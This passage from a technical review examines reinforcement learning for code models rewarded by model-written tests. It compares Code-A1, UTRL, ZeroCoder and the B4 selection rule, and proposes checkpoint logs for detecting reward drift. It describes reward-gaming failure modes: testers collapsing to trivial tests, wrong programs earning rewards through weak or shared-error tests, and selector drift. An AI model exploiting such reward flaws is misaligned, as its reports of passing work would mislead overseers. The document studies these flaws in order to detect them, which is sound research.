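| CURE | Programs labelled by human tests | LiveBench, original MBPP, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, CodeForces | No |
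| CoVer | Programs graded by human tests | The same five | No |
| Code-A1 | Reference solution | HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench | Yes, on the first two |
| UTRL | Reference solution | 945 TACO problems | No, but 202 tests per problem on average |

Code-A1's coder and tester are separate models with opposed rewards, so the tester isn't rewarded for making the coder's job easy. The tester can therefore read the coder's program and look for its particular weaknesses. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests are valid, which prevents it from writing nonsense tests that no program could pass. When the reward depended on validity alone, the tester ended up writing trivial tests.

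Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed and includes them in the coder's reward until new programs pass them. This makes the coder less dependent on the tests the tester writes at a given step.

One problem asks for all the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program didn't skip repeated numbers properly, but it passed all the supplied tests. After training, the tester wrote a test with the list [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0, for which the program returns the same set twice. CURE's labels would have counted this program as correct and given no positive reward to the test that exposed its bug.

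For the 7B coder, Code-A1 raised the MBPP+ score from 72.0% to 74.5%, while training on the tests supplied with the problems raised it to 74.2%. The paper calls the supplied tests human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, so people may not have written them. MBPP+'s extended tests make it less likely that false passes explain the overall gain, but the 0.3-point advantage of generated tests is still too small to be meaningful.

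Code-A1's ablation results give mixed support for its design. With the 1.5B model, removing the Mistake Book lowered the HumanEval+ score by 3 points but raised the MBPP+ score by 0.6. Hiding the coder's program from the tester lowered the HumanEval+ score by 4 points and the MBPP+ score by only 0.3.

The paper evaluates the tester separately, by its test accuracy and its mutation score, which is the share of deliberately broken programs that its tests reject. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the 1.5B model learned by imitating existing tests, its accuracy fell from 16.3% to 14.8%, while its mutation score rose from 22.3% to 29.5%. Code-A1 improved the 7B model on both measures, but mostly by making more of its tests correct. Accuracy rose from 28.7% to 37.2%, and the mutation score rose only from 51.3% to 53.1%.

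### UTRL's discrimination reward

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) also trains a separate coder and tester, in a system called UTRL. The tester writes a set of tests, and UTRL discards those that the reference solution fails. The discrimination reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test, whether or not those programs pass MBPP's tests. For Task 11, the "bnan" test would score 0.5 for catching two of the four programs, the "noon" test would score 0.25, and the wrong "bnn" test would score 0.

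A smaller part of the reward is for validity, which is the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by 12 if fewer than 12 were written. Without the minimum of 12, a single trivial test would get full marks for validity. When Lee and colleagues removed it, the tester collapsed to writing a few trivial tests. They tracked the number of tests during training, so their result shows the problem more directly than CoVer's scores do.

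They also compared UTRL with CURE, training the same 7B model on 4,500 CodeContests problems, as CURE's developers had. Each tester then helped choose among 32 programs by another model, Qwen3-8B, for each TACO problem:

| Tests used to choose | Chosen programs that were correct | Improvement over no selection |
|---|---|---|
| CURE's | 9.7% | 1.7 points |
| UTRL's | 14.1% | 6.1 points |
| TACO's own | 21.0% | 13.1 points |

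One would expect this if CURE's labels had taught its tester to overlook mistakes, but there are other explanations. For example, UTRL learns to write whole sets of tests that complement each other, while CURE writes them one at a time. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the labels.

UTRL's tests worked nearly as well as TACO's own as a reward for training the coder, with a 4B model solving 15.3% of the problems when trained on UTRL's tests and 15.9% when trained on TACO's. TACO's many tests make this a harder check than the original MBPP, though Shi and colleagues found that TACO's tests still accept some wrong programs.

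A faulty reference solution can still lead both systems to accept wrong tests. If it counts zeros as positive numbers, as MBPP's does, a test with the list [0, 1] and an expected output of 2 would count as valid. Both Code-A1 and UTRL would then reward the tester for failing correct programs and penalise the coder for writing them. If the tester instead gave the right answer, 1, UTRL would discard the test and Code-A1 would change the answer to 2.

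## Measuring drift when the model's own tests supply the reward

The basic version of ZeroCoder trains without reference solutions or human tests, so nothing in training would expose a mistake that the model's programs and tests share. Fan and colleagues therefore checked the rewards against official tests not used in training, and found that the rewards could become less accurate as training went on.

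### Choosing which programs to reward

For each problem, the model answers eight times as coder and eight times as tester. ZeroCoder runs every program on every test, and a selection rule picks a set of programs from the table of results. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, give a small example in which the task is to add two numbers. The first two programs are correct, and the last two tests have wrong expected outputs:

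| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The simplest rule, MaxPass, picks the program that passes the most tests. Here that is program 3, which is wrong.

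*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed grouping programs that produce identical results and scoring each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. The correct pair scores 2 × 3 = 6, program 3 scores 4 and program 4 scores 2, so the correct pair ranks first. CodeT assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other.

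B4 replaces the multiplication with a probability calculation. For each group, it supposes that these programs and the tests they pass are right and that everything else is wrong, then scores how well the table fits:

```
score = B(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + β)
        × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1)
```

B is the Beta function, a standard integral that most scientific software can compute. The group contains x of the N programs and passes y of the M tests. The remaining programs pass n1 of their m1 runs on the supposedly right tests and n0 of their m0 runs on the supposedly wrong ones. With α and β both at 10, the correct pair scores about ten times as high as program 3.

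A larger α favours larger groups, and a larger β reflects a stronger belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. B4(4,3) sets β to 10⁴ and α to 10³. Taken literally, that β means a wrong program passes a wrong test about once in 10,000 tries, but CURE's developers measured a rate of 9% for their own trained model. In the B4 paper, Chen and colleagues accept that this chance rises when a model misreads a problem and suggest a larger β for such cases, but by their own formula β should be smaller.

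### What happens when most programs share a mistake

Suppose that for Task 11, six of the eight programs delete every occurrence of the given character and the other two are correct. The model also wrote five tests. Three accept both kinds of program. The other two use the inputs "banana" and "a", but one expects the correct output, "bnan", and the other expects "bnn". Every program passes four tests, so they all tie under MaxPass. CodeT scores the wrong group 24 and the correct group 8, and B4(4,3) also ranks the wrong group higher.

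ZeroCoder gives a program a reward of 1 if it is in the selected set and 0 otherwise. GRPO then gives each wrong program here an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one −1.73. The average reward is the share of programs in the selected set, so it rises when the programs agree more, whether or not they are correct.

The tester's reward depends on the same set. ZeroCoder draws one program from it at random and computes

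```
reward = agreement + λ × (share of mutants that fail the test) + format
```

Agreement is 1 if the drawn program passes the test. The mutants, about 13 on average, are copies of that program with small deliberate changes. λ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during training. Format is −1 if the test doesn't run and 0 otherwise. In the Task 11 example, the drawn program deletes every occurrence, so the "bnn" test earns the agreement point and the "bnan" test doesn't. The mutation term can't correct this, because it rewards tests for checking precisely what the drawn program does, whether or not the program is correct.

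As printed, the formula would also give full mutation credit to a test that every program fails. The software probably excludes such tests, at least when it calculates the published mutation scores. Only 17.5% of the untrained 1.5B model's tests for LiveCodeBench were correct, so counting the wrong ones would have raised their mutation score far above the published 3.0%.

Before training, Fan and colleagues also removed problems whose tables held too little information, as measured by rank, the number of independent patterns in a table. The filter kept 990 to 1,396 of the 5,000 APPS training problems, depending on the model. On about half of the 5,000, no program passed any test, so self-written tests gave no signal on those problems, which probably included many of the hardest.

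### Selection noise and selector drift

Fan and colleagues measured the reward's accuracy by repeating the selection on 300 random training problems at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). At each checkpoint, they calculated selection noise, the share of selected programs that fail the official tests. With the fixed rules, it fluctuated and sometimes increased over training. They take this as evidence of selector drift, which occurs because a fixed rule no longer suits the model as it changes.

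Selection is noisy even before any drift. In the B4 paper, Chen and colleagues had Codex write 50 programs and 50 tests for each APPS problem. On problems where some programs were correct and some weren't, this share of the selected programs was wrong:

| APPS level | Random choice | MaxPass | CodeT | B4(4,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 63.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Interview | 84.4% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 59.6% |
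| Competition | 92.1% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 76.9% |

The best settings also depended on difficulty. A larger α helped on HumanEval and MBPP but hurt on APPS. The best α could therefore change as training makes problems easier for a model, which fits Fan and colleagues' explanation of the drift.

Another possible cause is that selection reinforces itself. If a group of wrong programs is slightly larger than the correct group, the reward makes it larger still, and the rule then picks it more reliably. The model could improve on problems where most of its programs start out correct and get worse on the others.

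More exact calculation wouldn't fix this. B4 treats the programs in a group as all right or all wrong. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) instead calculates the exact probability for each program. On 1,345 saved tables of results, the exact method never changed the selection under three default settings. Across 80 settings taken from earlier work, it changed 85 of 107,600 selections, with no consistent benefit. A fix therefore has to come from better settings or better evidence.

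Selection noise can miss drift because it depends partly on how good the coder is. It can stay flat while the rule gets worse. Suppose 40% of programs are correct and selection noise is 30%. The rule has halved the 60% error rate of choosing at random. If the coder improves to 60% correct and selection noise stays at 30%, the rule removes only a quarter of the errors. Reports of selection noise should therefore include the error rate of all the programs.

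The official APPS tests are also weak, as AlphaCode's developers found in their audit, so the measured noise is probably too low. If 20% of selected programs fail those tests and 10% of those that pass are also wrong, the true noise is 28%. Faulty tests that reject correct programs would raise the estimate. But if a model increasingly wrote programs with mistakes that APPS misses, it could drift without any rise in measured noise.

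### Recalibrating with ten labelled problems

Fan and colleagues' repair, DyB4, adjusts B4's two settings, α and β, during training. It needs ten problems with reference solutions and official tests. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems, and B4 selects programs under each of 80 combinations of α and β. ZeroCoder then uses the combination whose selected programs most often pass the official tests. This takes 2% of each step's time, and using 50 or 100 problems gave similar results.

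DyB4 had lower selection noise than the fixed rules throughout training. But the comparison partly favours DyB4, because its ten problems come from APPS, as do the 300 used to measure the noise. If APPS's tests miss a type of mistake, DyB4 can choose settings that allow that mistake, and the noise measurement will miss it too.

With ten problems, each of the 80 combinations of settings gets one of only 11 possible scores, so many must tie. It's surprising that such a coarse signal works, and one run per method isn't enough to show how reliable it is.

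### What the benchmark scores showed

Fan and colleagues also trained the coder without selection, rewarding a program only if it passed all of a set of self-written tests. In one version, the untrained model wrote the tests in advance and they never changed. In the other, the model wrote new tests during training but never trained as a tester. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with one program per problem:

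| Benchmark (problems) | Untrained | Fixed self-written tests | New self-written tests | ZeroCoder with B4(4,3) | ZeroCoder with DyB4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (378) | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (166) | 15.1% | 15.1% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| APPS introductory (60) | 60.0% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| APPS interview (180) | 23.3% | 21.7% | 18.9% | 31.1% | 32.8% |
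| APPS competition (60) | 18.3% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| CodeForces (300) | 8.0% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Average | 34.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 39.8% | 42.2% |

The problem counts for MBPP and LiveCodeBench are inferred from the published percentages. MBPP+ also has 378 tasks, but the 83.6% score suggests that the original MBPP tests were used, because a Qwen2.5-Coder model in the syntax-reward experiment scored 82.5% on those tests and 70.9% on MBPP+. If so, anyone with the saved programs could run the extra MBPP+ tests on the same tasks.

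Rewarding the model for code that passed a fixed set of its own tests lowered its MBPP score by 0.8 points, or three problems. On competition-level APPS problems, the number it solved fell from about 11 to 3. Someone who checked only MBPP would have concluded that the training did no harm.

The APPS result isn't conclusive either. A paired test gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.057, depending on how many of the three problems solved after training were among the 11 solved before. The paper's average gives these 60 problems the same weight as MBPP's 378, so they account for more than half of its fall. The 7B model's starting score is also oddly high, given that Qwen3-4B did at least as well on LiveCodeBench and CodeForces but solved only one of the 60. The 7B model may have memorized some APPS solutions, which have been public for years, and training may have disrupted that memory.

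If the damage was real, drift in the tests can't explain it, because the tests never changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests were too weak to challenge an improving coder. Another plausible cause is that incorrect tests rejected correct programs. The untrained model got 69% of its MBPP tests right, so if a problem had five independent tests, all five would be right only 16% of the time. Otherwise, at least one test would be wrong and a correct program would fail.

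ZeroCoder did better, but it both trained the tester and replaced the all-tests rule with a selection rule. A run that used selection with an untrained tester would show which change mattered. The closest evidence is that removing the mutation reward from the DyB4 version lowered the 7B model's average from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above the untrained score.

DyB4's lead over the fixed rules is also uncertain. When training with those rules also used rewards from the same ten labelled problems, the best of them averaged 37.4%, compared with 42.2% for DyB4. But B4(4,3) scored 39.8% without the labelled problems and 37.1% with them. Ten labels are unlikely to make a model worse, so differences of 2 or 3 points between runs may be chance.

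The paper compares DyB4 with training on official solutions and tests, which gave 43.2%. This result suggests only that DyB4 can nearly match a reward based on APPS's weak human-written tests.

### Why test accuracy fell on one benchmark only

Fan and colleagues evaluated the tester on MBPP and on 323 LiveCodeBench problems:

| 7B model | Test accuracy, LiveCodeBench | Mutation score, LiveCodeBench | Test accuracy, MBPP | Mutation score, MBPP |
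|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.4% | 6.2% | 69.1% | 14.6% |
| MaxPass | 74.1% | 18.9% | 72.0% | 37.3% |
| CodeT | 91.3% | 15.2% | 72.5% | 36.8% |
| B4(4,3) | 75.2% | 20.1% | 69.6% | 36.5% |
| DyB4 | 85.8% | 18.0% | 74.1% | 38.6% |

With B4(4,3), test accuracy fell by 9 points on LiveCodeBench and barely changed on MBPP, while mutation scores rose on both. These results could mean that the tester drifted and MBPP didn't detect it, but other explanations fit as well.

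Tests that reject more mutants may be harder to get right, because unusual inputs reject more mutants but their expected outputs are harder to work out. Across the nine versions of this model that ZeroCoder trained, with and without labelled problems, the three with LiveCodeBench mutation scores near 15% had test accuracies of 87% to 91%, while the four with scores of about 19% or more had accuracies of 68% to 77%. MBPP's short functions may be simple enough for the model to predict their outputs even on unusual inputs.

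The tester's starting accuracy on LiveCodeBench may also have overstated its skill. LiveCodeBench problem statements include example inputs and outputs, and a tester that copied them would write accurate tests that reject few mutants. The untrained model's tests fit this pattern. If training taught the tester to write its own tests instead, its accuracy would fall without any loss of skill. Recalculating accuracy without the copied examples would show whether this happened.

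On MBPP, part of the remaining 30% may be impossible to fix, because of the benchmark's vague descriptions and faulty reference solutions.

The fall could also be partly due to chance. With 323 problems, a 9-point fall is too large to come from the choice of problems alone, but runs of the same method differed by more than that. MaxPass had an accuracy of 74.1% without the ten labelled problems and 87.3% with them, and another version of B4 went from 68.4% to 82.7%. Several runs of one method would show how much of this is random.

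The fall in accuracy may not have harmed the reward. The mutation score rose from 0.062 to 0.201, and if it counts only right tests, it can stand in for the first term of CURE's μ. With a 10% chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test, μ would rise from about 0.05 to 0.18. That gain would disappear only if the chance rose above 60%, which would require the model's code and tests to share most of their errors.

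### Shared errors between code and tests

Konstantinou and colleagues found that models catch fewer faults when they write tests after the faulty code than when they write them from the description alone. The tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, so they probably caught more faults because their expected outputs were better. Line coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, was 95% to 99% in both conditions and didn't explain the difference. Asking models that could see the code to reason step by step or verify their tests didn't close the gap.

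*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) reports the same basic effect, though its results suggest that a model's own code misleads it less than code from elsewhere. ZeroCoder's tester sees only the problem statement, so incorrect code can't mislead it in this way. But it shares its parameters with the coder and can misread the statement in the same way.

CodeT's assumption that wrong programs rarely agree is doubtful too. Ma and colleagues, who developed SAGA, found that models' errors cluster tightly, so when programs are selected by agreement, the largest group can easily be wrong. They also warn that tests written by models may concentrate on the kinds of mistakes models make.

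In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, a 2025 study from the AI company Cohere, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues had programmers check generated tests for 300 Python samples. The programmers judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. When run on programs, the generated tests gave results that barely agreed with those of expert-written tests, with a kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa between two groups of human experts was 0.77. Of the programs that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

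False fails of this kind affect some problems more than others. Gureja and colleagues used generated tests to choose training examples, and requiring a program to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points. Requiring more than two made the model worse, and hard problems disappeared from the data fastest. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates the chosen examples, so the study doesn't show how the errors develop in reinforcement learning. The results suggest recording false fails by problem difficulty, since an average could hide the loss of hard problems.

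Keeping some evidence fixed can limit shared errors. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) evolves programs and tests together while a model solves a problem, without training the model. It treats generated tests as unreliable evidence but effectively rules out any program that fails the examples in the problem statement. These fixed examples help only with the mistakes they expose. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, BACE beat a leading method that doesn't generate tests by 5.0 points on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

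### Drift in the model with a fixed reward

A model can also change in unwanted ways while its reward stays the same. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) describes training a 3B Qwen2.5-Coder model on 311 MBPP tasks. The reward came from MBPP's human-written tests, not from tests the model wrote. The baseline used GRPO alone. A second version also trained the model to compare its own programs and repair the failed ones, using the same small set of trainable parameters.

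| Measure | Untrained | GRPO only, round 5 | With extra training, round 5 | With extra training, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programs that passed | not measured | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| KL divergence from the untrained model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| HumanEval | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Held-out MBPP | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.2% |

KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their values before training. In round 5, it was about 34 times as large with the extra training as with GRPO alone. The training pass rate rose from 59.3% in the first round to 69.6% in the sixth, and the average length of the programs used in training fell from 185 tokens to 86. The HumanEval score fell by only 2.6 points by round 5, on a single random seed, so that drop alone would be weak evidence that the model had changed.

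A large KL divergence doesn't prove that the model got worse, since learning also changes a model's outputs. In a shorter trial, the version with the highest divergence had the best held-out MBPP score and the worst HumanEval score. The extra training also added updates and sometimes used MBPP's reference solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning to judge code. Batjargal and Tomuro consider the divergence and the shorter outputs more informative than the small differences in scores, which is reasonable as long as both are treated as reasons to investigate further.

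*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer split between training and outside results. The model learned to insert bugs into programs and fix them, with existing tests used to check the fixes. It got better at fixing bugs written by models but worse at fixing those written by people. Adding 900 reference bugs to training raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play.

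To tell which role had changed, they also ran successive versions of the bug writer against one saved fixer, then successive fixers against one saved bug writer. The same method works for a coder and a tester.

### What to log at each checkpoint

Before training, set aside at least 100 problems that the training won't use and whose tests are stronger than those of APPS or MBPP. For each problem, save some programs known to be correct and some known to be wrong, from the untrained model and from an unrelated one. Then, at each checkpoint, have the model write new programs and tests for these problems, calculate the rewards as in training, and record:

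- **The coder's results:** the share of programs that are correct, next to the average reward.
- **The reward's errors:** the share of wrong programs that earn it and the share of correct programs that don't, by difficulty. These give J. For a selection rule, also record selection noise and the error rate of a random choice.
- **The quality of the tests:** test accuracy without copied examples, and the share of the saved wrong programs that the right tests reject.
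- **Shared errors:** how often the model's wrong programs pass its wrong tests, compared with wrong programs from the unrelated model.
- **Changes in the model:** the share of groups in which every program gets the same reward, the KL divergence and the length of the programs.

Evaluators can use the saved programs to judge the tester separately from the coder. If a new tester rejects fewer of the same wrong programs than an old one did, the tests have become weaker. If it does just as well on the saved programs but the reward still gets less accurate, the coder may be making new mistakes or the selection rule may no longer suit it.

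Each failure should leave a different pattern:

| Failure | What the training log shows | What the trusted problems show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests become permissive | More groups with equal rewards | Test accuracy stays high, but the tests reject fewer saved wrong programs |
| Code and tests share more errors | Reward rises or holds steady | The model's wrong programs pass its wrong tests more often than the unrelated model's do |
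| The selection rule no longer fits | Often nothing unusual | Selection noise moves closer to the error rate of a random choice, though the tests are no worse |
| Tests reject more correct programs | Fewer rewards, especially on hard problems | Test accuracy falls and more correct programs go unrewarded |
| The coder changes outside the tested behaviour | KL divergence rises or programs get much shorter | Scores fall on problems or bugs from other sources |

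Test accuracy or mutation score alone would not distinguish some of these cases. An accuracy of 75% can mean that the tester is failing or that it is attempting harder tests, and running the tests on the saved wrong programs helps show which. Mutants are a poor substitute for those programs because small random changes don't resemble a misreading of the problem.

These checks needn't take long. DyB4's calibration on ten problems took 11 seconds of a 574-second training step, so a check on 100 problems might take about two minutes and could run every ten steps. Small changes between neighbouring checkpoints will mostly be noise, so it makes sense to use the same problems at every checkpoint and repeat the training with several seeds. A person should also read some programs that earned the reward and passed the trusted tests, since a mistake that both sets of tests miss won't show up in any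 of these numbers.
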